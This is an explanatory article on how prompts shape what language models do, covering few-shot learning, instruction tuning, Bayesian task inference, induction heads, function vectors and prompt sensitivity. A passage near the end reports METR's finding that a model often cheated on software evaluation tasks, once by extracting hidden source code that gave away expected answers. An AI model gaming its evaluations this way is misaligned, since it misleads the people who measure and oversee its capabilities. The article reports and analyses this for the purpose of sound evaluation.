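# How prompts bring out or suppress what language models can do, and how models respond to uncertainty

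## What a prompt is and what it can change

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to continue or answer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, is trained on a very large amount of text and produces new text one small piece at a time. The same model can fail at a task with one wording and succeed with another. This makes it hard to judge from a few tries what a model can do, or to know whether to reword a request that goes badly or give up.

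The prompt is usually only part of the context, which is everything the model takes in before it produces the next piece of text. The context includes the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and often a system prompt, which contains instructions from a developer or provider that the user usually can't see. Models can now take in much more context than they once could. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had room for 2,048 tokens (roughly, word pieces), or a few pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for a 2026 model, lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens.

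### Tokens and probabilities

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. If $x$ is the context and $y$ is a continuation made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

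$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3) that turn a context into probabilities. Prompting changes only $x$, not the weights. In the formula, every token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next, so a reply that begins with a wrong approach tends to continue with it.

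Suppose someone wants the French for "bread" and types "Translate into French: bread" (the numbers in this example are invented). The model gives "pain", the right answer, a probability of 0.35. It gives a comma 0.30, because the text so far could easily be the start of a list (bread, butter, milk), and spreads the rest over other tokens. If the person instead types "English: bread" and, on the next line, "French:", the probability of "pain" rises to 0.93. The weights, and whatever they encode about French, are the same in both cases. The second wording fits fewer kinds of document, and in nearly all of them the French word comes next.

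In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured how adding one word to a prompt changed the model's gender bias. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probability that the next word would be female (woman, female) with the probability that it would be male. The average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio was −1.11, so male words were typically about three times as likely, assuming a natural logarithm. Adding "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", lowered the average to −2.14, making male words about eight and a half times as likely. Adding "incompetent" instead left the average close to the original, at −1.15, a contrast few people would have guessed from the words' meanings.

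The software usually draws tokens at random from the distribution, so each reply is one sample, and the same prompt may produce a different reply next time. Users of older models could often look at the probabilities directly, but that is less common now. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the settings that control randomness and those that return token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. Anyone outside the company then has to estimate the distribution by running the same prompt many times and counting the replies.

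### Examples in place of training

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text. Researchers usually adapted such models to a particular job by fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on thousands of solved examples of that job. Brown and colleagues instead put the solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, followed by one unsolved case for the model to complete. They called this the few-shot setting. The one-shot setting uses a single example, and the zero-shot setting uses an instruction and no examples. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for the largest model.

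| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (detailed questions on Wikipedia matter) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

On WebQuestions, GPT-3's few-shot score passed the 37.4% of T5-11B, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, though a more specialised version of T5 reached 44.7%. So examples in the prompt could sometimes replace training on the task. But on tests that require comparing two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

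It is less obvious how the examples helped, but LAMBADA provides a clue. The missing word is always the last in its sentence, but a bare passage doesn't show this, so a model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. When the researchers laid out the examples as fill-in-the-blank exercises, the pattern showed that exactly one word should follow. The examples are very unlikely to have taught GPT-3 any English, but they did specify the form of the answer. A single example was worse than none, which the researchers thought might be because the model needs several to pick up the pattern.

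Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that few-shot examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one. If so, a good description should work as well as examples. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an output matches a reference translation. On the larger of the two models they used, the prompt format from the original GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler format, with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to that format lowered the score to 27.6. The outputs suggested that the score fell because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story and carried its content into the translation.

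The evidence only partly supports the thesis. It covers one language pair, and on the smaller model the colon layout scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for ten examples in the original format, although a prompt announcing a "masterful French translator" scored 26.5. Brown and colleagues had also reported 38.3 with 64 examples on a model that was probably the same size as the larger one. That was higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell obtained, and limits on the service kept them from rerunning the test. They did establish that a well-chosen wording can replace ten examples when the model already has the skill, and that the published zero-shot scores understated GPT-3's ability.

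This contradicts the GPT-3 paper less than it may seem to. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns from the examples or recognises a task from its training, and they expected the answer to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since a few dozen sentence pairs cannot supply a vocabulary. They thought the model was more likely to be learning from the prompt when it unscrambled words or used a made-up word after one definition.

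### From completing text to carrying out requests

Prompting a base model means writing a text whose likely continuation is what one wants. A plain request often fails to do this. Fortune (2022) described how GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond by writing more requests of the same sort. This is a reasonable prediction, since lists of such requests exist on the web, but it doesn't help the person asking.

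OpenAI addressed this with a second stage of training, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, many of them from real customers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs from the models, and a separate model learned to predict the rankings. The researchers used the predicted rankings as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, and named the result InstructGPT. People preferred its outputs to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, so most of the gap remained even with careful prompting.

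These ratings measure how well an output suited the person asking, so a model can score higher without becoming more capable. The same training at first lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed some of the original text prediction back in. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, too little to teach much that was new. The small amount of training isn't conclusive evidence, but another finding also supports this interpretation. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do those tasks too,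 with more careful prompting.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes how users went from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what they want. The model still works by predicting tokens. The software joins the system prompt, the request and the reply into one long text, and training has made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

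A third stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one, starting directly from a base model. A fixed prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks first and answers afterwards. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic the model produced 16 attempts, and simple rules gave each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. Training then made an attempt more or less probable according to its standing within the group:

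$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, there is no basis for favoring any of them, so the method depends on a model that already succeeds sometimes. This model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, was 15.6% at the start of training and rose to 77.9% by the end.

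The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. To make its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the same base model and alternated between training it to imitate example responses and using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval, but its AIME score (79.8%) was little different from R1-Zero's, so training a model to follow instructions turned out to be largely separate from training it to solve problems.

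Some older advice about prompts also fails for reasoning models. Guo and colleagues found that few-shot examples consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse, and they recommend describing the problem directly and stating the output format. Step-by-step reasoning, which people used to request in the prompt, is now partly controlled by a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes a parameter that controls how much reasoning the model writes before its answer, and its advice to encourage the model to "think" applies when that parameter is set to "none". Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, see a regular pattern in which people discover a behaviour through prompts and developers then train it into models.

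Some prompt text has become unnecessary as a result. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding tool for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Context still matters, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide warns that because the model follows instructions better than its predecessors, it can also be more sensitive to stray ones, and unclear guidance in a forgotten file may make it stop work early.

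### Capability, default behaviour and score

A model's capability is what it can do under some input and setup, while its default behaviour is what it does when someone asks in the ordinary way. A score describes how the model performed with one setup, including the prompt, scoring rule and number of attempts, but people often quote it as though it were the capability.

GPT-3's translation results show how a model's capability, its default behaviour and its score can differ. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that in the worst failures under the original zero-shot prompt, the model had written another French sentence, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in. Its default behaviour under that prompt was often not to translate. With the colon layout it scored 33.3, so its capability was at least that high. The original prompt's score of 18.7 averaged real translations with non-attempts,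 so it describes neither well. Reynolds and McDonell recommended that testers report results with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task. They predicted that zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be close once those cases were removed, but they did not run that comparison.

Scores can also change when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on AIME with a single attempt at each problem. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. With commercial products, it may be unclear what a score measures because, as Afridi and colleagues point out, the system being tested now includes software that chooses between models and supplies tools.

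Success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure. A model that solves a set of fresh problems can solve problems of that kind, but failure shows only that it didn't solve them under that setup. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the model's score and the best score anyone could get from it, remains unknown until someone tries to raise the score.

### Three situations that all go by the name of uncertainty

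People call a model "uncertain" in situations that have little in common. Sometimes the request has several reasonable readings. Brown and colleagues give the example of asking for a table of world records for the 200m dash, where it isn't clear what format the table should have or what belongs in it. It could list men's records, women's records, or both. A model could have all the relevant facts and still have no way to tell which table the person wanted.

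Sometimes a request is clear but the model lacks the answer. For example, the question of what year a particular village post office closed has one right answer, which may have appeared in the training text once or never.

Sometimes the answer is in the weights but the form of the input is unfamiliar. This seems to be the case with WebQuestions, where GPT-3 answered 14.4% of the questions correctly with no examples and 41.5% with a few dozen. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they could have supplied few of the facts tested, and most of the extra correct answers must already have been in the model. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions, or of the expected answers, was unlike GPT-3's training data.

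The probabilities alone do not show which of these cases applies. Suppose a model splits the probability for its next token evenly between two options. They might be "Men" and "Women" at the head of the records table, two candidate years for the post office, or the start of an answer and the start of another question. The split looks the same each time, but asking the user would help only with the table, a reference source only with the post office, and a clearer layout or a few examples only with the unfamiliar form. Real tests often mix the cases. On Natural Questions, examples doubled GPT-3's score, but only to 29.9%. Brown and colleagues suspected both that the kind of question was unfamiliar and that the facts were too fine-grained for the model to have retained.

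## How a prompt selects an ability inside the model

In the bread example, the better layout worked by narrowing down what kind of document the model was continuing. Some researchers have built a statistical theory on this idea, in which the model in effect infers the task from the prompt. Others have looked inside the network for the parts that respond to examples and instructions. The two approaches agree fairly well, although most of the evidence from inside networks comes from models much smaller than those in use now.

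### Guessing the task

Documents tend to stick to one subject and one form. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the first few words that the text is a biography. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that models use the same skill when a prompt contains examples. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 predicts "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from lists like this, but the lines resemble pieces of biographies.

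If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $t$ a possible task, the theory is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(y \mid t, x)\, p(t \mid x), \qquad p(t \mid x) \propto p(x \mid t)\, p(t).$$

The probability of an answer is the average of its probability under each possible task, weighted by how probable that task is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, that weight depends on how common the task was to begin with, $p(t)$, and how likely the prompt's text is under that task, $p(x \mid t)$.

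Suppose someone wants the largest city in each country. Their prompt gives examples in the form "France: Paris" and ends with "Canada:", and they hope for Toronto rather than Ottawa, the capital. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model considers only two tasks, "capital" and "largest city", and use invented numbers. Lists of capitals are much more common on the web than lists of largest cities, so "capital" starts with a probability of 0.9 and "largest city" with 0.1. Under either task, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other task's answer 0.1, because people sometimes confuse the two, for example by writing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

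| Examples in the prompt | Odds of "largest city" to "capital" | Probability of "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 0.18 |
| France: Paris | 1 to 9 | 0.18 |
| The above and Australia: Sydney | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The above and Turkey: Istanbul | 9 to 1 | 0.82 |
| The above and Brazil: São Paulo | 81 to 1 | 0.89 |

The Paris example doesn't change the odds, because it is equally probable under both tasks. Each of the others is nine times as probable under "largest city", so each multiplies the odds of that task by nine. The model's knowledge of Canadian cities is the same in every row. A tester who chose France, Japan and Egypt as examples would conclude that the model doesn't know the largest city in Canada.

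Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of selection works in a simplified world. In that world, a hidden Markov model generates each training document by moving between unseen states and emitting tokens, with probabilities set by a hidden concept. A prompt made of examples differs from these documents because it joins unrelated passages, whereas a biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each example therefore provides some evidence about the task but also introduces some error from the unnatural join. Let $r_n$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong task to its probability under the right one, divided by the number of examples, $n$. The examples multiply the odds of the wrong task against the right one by $e^{n r_n}$. If the evidence outweighs the error, then as $n$ grows, $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the wrong task's weight shrinks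 towards zero, and the model's error rate approaches the lowest that any predictor could achieve. When the tasks are too alike for that, the error rate still falls as the individual examples get longer, so the inputs carry information about the task even apart from their answers.

The researchers also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. This ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. The networks also showed two odd behaviors of real models that the theorem doesn't cover. The order of the examples affected the result, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few. GPT-3 had similarly done worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none.

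### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

The theorem concerns an ideal predictor in an artificial world. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't show that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language trigger Bayesian inference. The theory also doesn't require the model to carry out the Bayesian calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the inference as "amortized", which means that training builds a procedure whose outputs approximate those of Bayes' rule. The model reuses that procedure without explicitly listing tasks and their probabilities.

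In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one consequence of the theory. If a Bayesian predictor gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and then generates ten more tosses from its own forecasts, its forecast may rise or fall in any one run, but it must average 60% over many runs. Statisticians call this the martingale property. The language models violated it, and their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out the exact version of the theory, but not a rough version in which examples shift the odds between tasks in the right direction.

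People now mostly prompt models with a description of the task and few or no examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as a change to the starting probabilities $p(t)$ and measures its value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. In one setting, where the task is to predict a number from five inputs, making a fully reliable description a hundred times as precise raised its value from about 6 examples to about 106. If the description had a one in ten chance of being about the wrong task, the same change raised its value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7, because nothing in the prompt could show whether to trust it. Once the prompt also held 100 examples, the unreliable description was worth another 83.5 examples, because the examples in the prompt largely showed whether it applied.

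These figures are for an ideal predictor. To see what real models do, Nguyen and colleagues showed six of them a few numbers scattered around an unknown mean, stated how widely the numbers scatter, and asked for the next one. The prompt also described where the mean was likely to be. If the description is as informative as $c$ examples and points to $m$, and the $n$ numbers shown average $\bar{y}$, the best guess is

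$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c + n}.$$

If a description points to 510 and is as informative as 36 examples, and four numbers average 560, the best guess is 515. Models that answered without reasoning gave such precise descriptions far too little weight, and none got a third of the benefit an ideal predictor would get from them. With reasoning turned on, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had errors very close to the ideal predictor's.

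Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same in an animal-guessing game and in made-up protein worlds with stated probabilities. After a series of clues, models without reasoning gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below an ideal player's. With reasoning, the model Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player in the simpler protein worlds. But the reasoning models wrote out the calculation. The results are therefore good evidence about how well reasoning models handle stated probabilities, but weak evidence about how a network picks a task from a bare list of examples, where the prompt gives no probabilities and the model may write nothing before its answer.

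In the same study, researchers asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers broke a basic rule of probability, for nearly every model and rule they tried. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma. The models could apply the rules when the context included their earlier answers.

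### Heads that copy patterns

The statistical theory describes a model's inputs and outputs. To explain what happens between them, researchers study transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token's position and revises it in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

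*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head makes "sat" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", the later head matches "cat" to that information and raises the probability of "sat". The researchers call the later head an induction head and identify such heads by showing the model a random string of tokens twice. Since random strings have no meaning and didn't appear in training, a head that predicts the second copy must be using the first.

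The Anthropic researchers suggested that induction heads account for most of what models gain from context. They followed 34 models through training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which it formed induction heads and became much better at using earlier text. Changing the architecture to alter when the heads could form also changed when the improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the benefit of context. For large models, the researchers had only correlations and described their case as circumstantial.

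Literal copying can't explain much few-shot prompting, though. If a prompt gives "pain" as the French for "bread" and then asks for the French for "milk", a head that only copies would raise the probability of "pain" again, because it followed "French:" last time. Olsson and colleagues knew this and proposed that the heads also match more loosely, treating similar things as repeats. They found heads that seemed to do this, but later work has attributed few-shot prompting mostly to a different mechanism.

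### Vectors that carry a task

Two groups found in 2023 that a model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector that researchers can extract and reuse. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel et al., 2023) used prompts made of pairs joined by arrows, such as "hot → cold, big → small, up →". The hidden state at the last arrow, in a middle layer, held information about the task. When the researchers copied that state into a prompt that had a new word and an arrow but no examples, the model carried out the task on the new word.

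Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "small". They replaced one head's output in a shuffled prompt with its average from the unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Heads that produced a large recovery must carry information about the task. Adding up the average outputs of the heads with the largest recoveries gives a single function vector, which can trigger the task in a prompt without examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used the same method with 100 heads in Llama 2 7B, about a tenth of the total.

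Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector works like a reference to a function, which later layers apply to whatever word the prompt supplies. They also checked whether the vector just makes certain words more probable, such as a list of common opposites, and found that this explains only part of the effect. Adding the vector in the late layers had almost no effect, which fits their conclusion because few layers remain to act on it.

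Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing their output with an average that holds nothing specific to the prompt, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy sharply. Disabling induction heads at first seemed to reduce it somewhat too, but some heads score fairly high on both measures. When the researchers left the strongest function-vector heads alone, disabling induction heads in models above a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

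Much of the conflict with the earlier work comes from what each group measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect this difference, and in most models affect it more than function-vector heads do, but that it is a poor measure of few-shot accuracy. Model size also matters, since both kinds of head were about equally important in their smallest model. They also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, while the reverse never happened. They guess that copying helps the network learn the more abstract mechanism.

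Induction heads remain important for picking up patterns of tokens, the job that defines them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of this on artificial sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse, while disabling random heads made little difference. Induction heads and function vectors may also not be fully separate mechanisms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern of abstract roles rather than of particular tokens, and finds that their output behaves like a function vector.

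How a vector comes to represent a task is still uncertain. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector would resemble a typical example more than a rule.

### Recognising a task and learning one

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, so a glowing film review might be marked "negative". Accuracy hardly fell on many classification and multiple-choice tests. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer.

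The theory of task guessing can explain this. In the cities prompt, an example such as "France: Lima" is about equally improbable under "capital" and "largest city", so it barely changes their relative odds. It still shows that a country is followed by a city, which rules out many other tasks. Wrong answers do harm when another task explains them better, or when the pairing of inputs with answers is the only clue to the task. Todd and colleagues relied on the second case when they spoiled their prompts by shuffling the answers.

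Later studies narrowed the claim. Wei and colleagues, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), reversed the labels consistently instead of scrambling them. Small models mostly kept using the labels in their usual sense, while the largest ones tended to follow the reversal. Kossen and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships But Is Not Conventional Learning* (2024), examined probabilities as well as final answers. They found that labels in the prompt nearly always affect predictions, but that preferences from training are hard to overcome completely.

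Examples may serve two purposes, which would help explain these results. They can identify a task the model already knows, which researchers call task recognition, or the model can learn a new relation between inputs and answers from them, which researchers call task learning. Sorting reviews into positive and negative is a familiar task, so the model can rely largely on recognition, and random labels do little to prevent that. When the labels are reversed, recognition leads to the wrong answer, and the model has to learn the new relation from the examples. Brown and colleagues made roughly this distinction when they contrasted translation with using a made-up word.

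Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning. A hidden state can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The recognition heads move the arrow into a small part of the space that corresponds to the task, and the learning heads then turn it within that part towards the correct label. On this account, random labels would mainly disturb the second step.

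This distinction gives anyone whose model performs poorly an easy check, which is to scramble the answers in the prompt's examples. If the score doesn't change, the examples probably only identify the task, and a clear instruction may work as well. If the score collapses, the model relies on how the examples pair inputs with answers, so those pairings need to be correct.

### Roles and characters

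A prompt such as "You are a ruthless negotiator" contains no examples and barely states a task, yet it changes much of what a model writes. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied how this happens. They gave models some system prompts that asked for a character trait and others that asked for its opposite, then subtracted the average hidden state for the second group from the average for the first. This gave them a direction in the network's internal space. Adding it to the hidden state made replies show more of the trait, with no change to the prompt. The hidden state's position along this direction at the end of a prompt also predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. A written role description therefore seems to work at least partly by moving the hidden state along such a direction.

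Adding a vector in this way is known as activation steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked how it combines with examples. They chose five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt showed up to 128 statements with the persona's yes-or-no answer to whether it would say such a thing, and then a new statement. At the same time they steered the model towards or away from the persona. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering, their formula is

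$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

This is the task-guessing theory written in log odds, so effects add instead of multiplying. The constant $b$ sets the starting log odds, and steering shifts them by $a\,m$ regardless of the examples. Each example adds less evidence than the last because the exponent $1-\alpha$ is below one.

With invented values of $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and no steering, the persona's answer has a probability of 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The behaviour barely changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

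For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths the researchers had held back correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also worked when sentences about finance had swapped sentiment labels, so it covers at least one case where the model has to learn a new mapping. But very strong steering broke the pattern, steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula describes averages over many prompts and can't predict the response to a particular one. It does show how a slightly longer context can shift a model into a different character when the same addition earlier would have had almost no effect.

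### Why equal meanings give different outputs

Two wordings may seem like the same request to a person, but they are different strings of tokens. One may be more typical of exam papers and the other of internet forums, so the model assigns different probabilities to the possible continuations. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tried to describe more precisely how such a difference travels through the network.

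Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two wordings produce at some layer, and let $g$ be the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability of a given next token changes as the hidden state moves away from $h_0$. For small differences,

$$\Delta \log p \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta \log p| \lesssim \|g\| \, \|h_1 - h_0\|.$$

The change in log probability is at most about the size of the gradient times the distance between the two states. If a network pulled equivalent prompts together as it processed them, the distance would shrink, and the outputs would have to agree. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier does this with images of the same class for most of its depth. They found the opposite in language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the states for two wordings of the same question grew from almost nothing in the first layers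 to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising.

They tested 11 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on questions from five datasets, with 12 templates for the wording. To check that the distance matters, they replaced the hidden state from one wording with the hidden state from the other at a chosen layer, which makes the distance there zero. In Qwen1.5 4B, on a set of school science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 before the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical ratio between the two probabilities fell from about 12 to about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

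The evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because a large upper bound allows a large change but doesn't prove that one occurs. If the gradient is 0.1 in size and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, but the actual change is close to zero when the two wordings differ in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The bound also relies on an approximation that holds for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair either, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to the same length before measuring and apparently didn't do so for the language models. Hidden states in transformers often get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even when their directions stay much the same.

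The swap is better evidence because it shows the effect of changing something. But a swap at the very end of the network would make the outputs identical by construction, so it isn't surprising that later swaps work better. The swap also isn't a remedy, since it makes two wordings produce the same answer whether or not that answer is right.

Some of the more practical findings don't depend on the bound. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, stray spaces and punctuation less, and paraphrases least. A misspelt word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged, so the order is the reverse of what one would expect from a human reader. In all but two of the models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the choice of question did.

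Part of the measured sensitivity to wording arises because templates that ask the same question call for different forms of reply. Some end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others ask the question politely and stop. A full sentence is a sensible reply to the polite version, so the letter "B" is less likely to be the next token even if the model has the right answer. Measurement is needed to show how much current models still vary once the form of the answer is fixed.

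Other rewordings change what the prompt emphasizes. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept the sentence pairs the same but varied whether the prompt stressed support, conflict or missing information. They argue that such prompts push judgments in a particular direction, and that testers should record the direction as well as the amount of change. A prompt that makes a model more likely to report contradictions may leave its overall accuracy unchanged, because the extra contradictions it correctly identifies are offset by false ones.

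## Telling a missing ability from one the prompt did not reach

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. One real success proves the ability exists, but failures can never rule it out, because nobody can try every possible setup.

A success is evidence of an ability only if the model did not get it by cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those runs out, with a 95% confidence interval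 from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

Even the lowest estimate has a problem, because a model that cheats on a task might still have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Finding the cause of a failure

To find out why a model fails, it helps to change one thing at a time and keep each fix in place while trying the next. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about the number of days between two dates, and it gets 30 right. The numbers in this example are invented.

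| Step | What the tester finds | Correct | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failed replies | 24 contain the right number with a comma, such as "1,204", which the scoring program rejects | 54 | These were never failures |
| Reword the request | 13 answers were one too high because the model counted both dates, and the new wording rules this out | 67 | The model could do the calculation, but the request was unclear |
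| Add solved examples | Almost nothing changes | 68 | The model probably already understood the task |
| Allow more reasoning | The model works through the months one by one | 91 | It can do these calculations if it writes out the steps |
| Try the last 9 questions ten times each | 6 come out right at least once | 97 | The model is unreliable on these 6, or got lucky |
| Let the model run code | The last 3 come out right | 100 | It can write a program for the task, which says little about whether it can calculate without one |

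If the model had still failed some questions, the tester could have fine-tuned it. The early steps mostly remove obstacles, while the later ones add something, such as a calculator or new training, so success at an early step is better evidence of what the model can do by itself. A tester who started by letting the model run code might have got a high score immediately and never noticed that the request was unclear.

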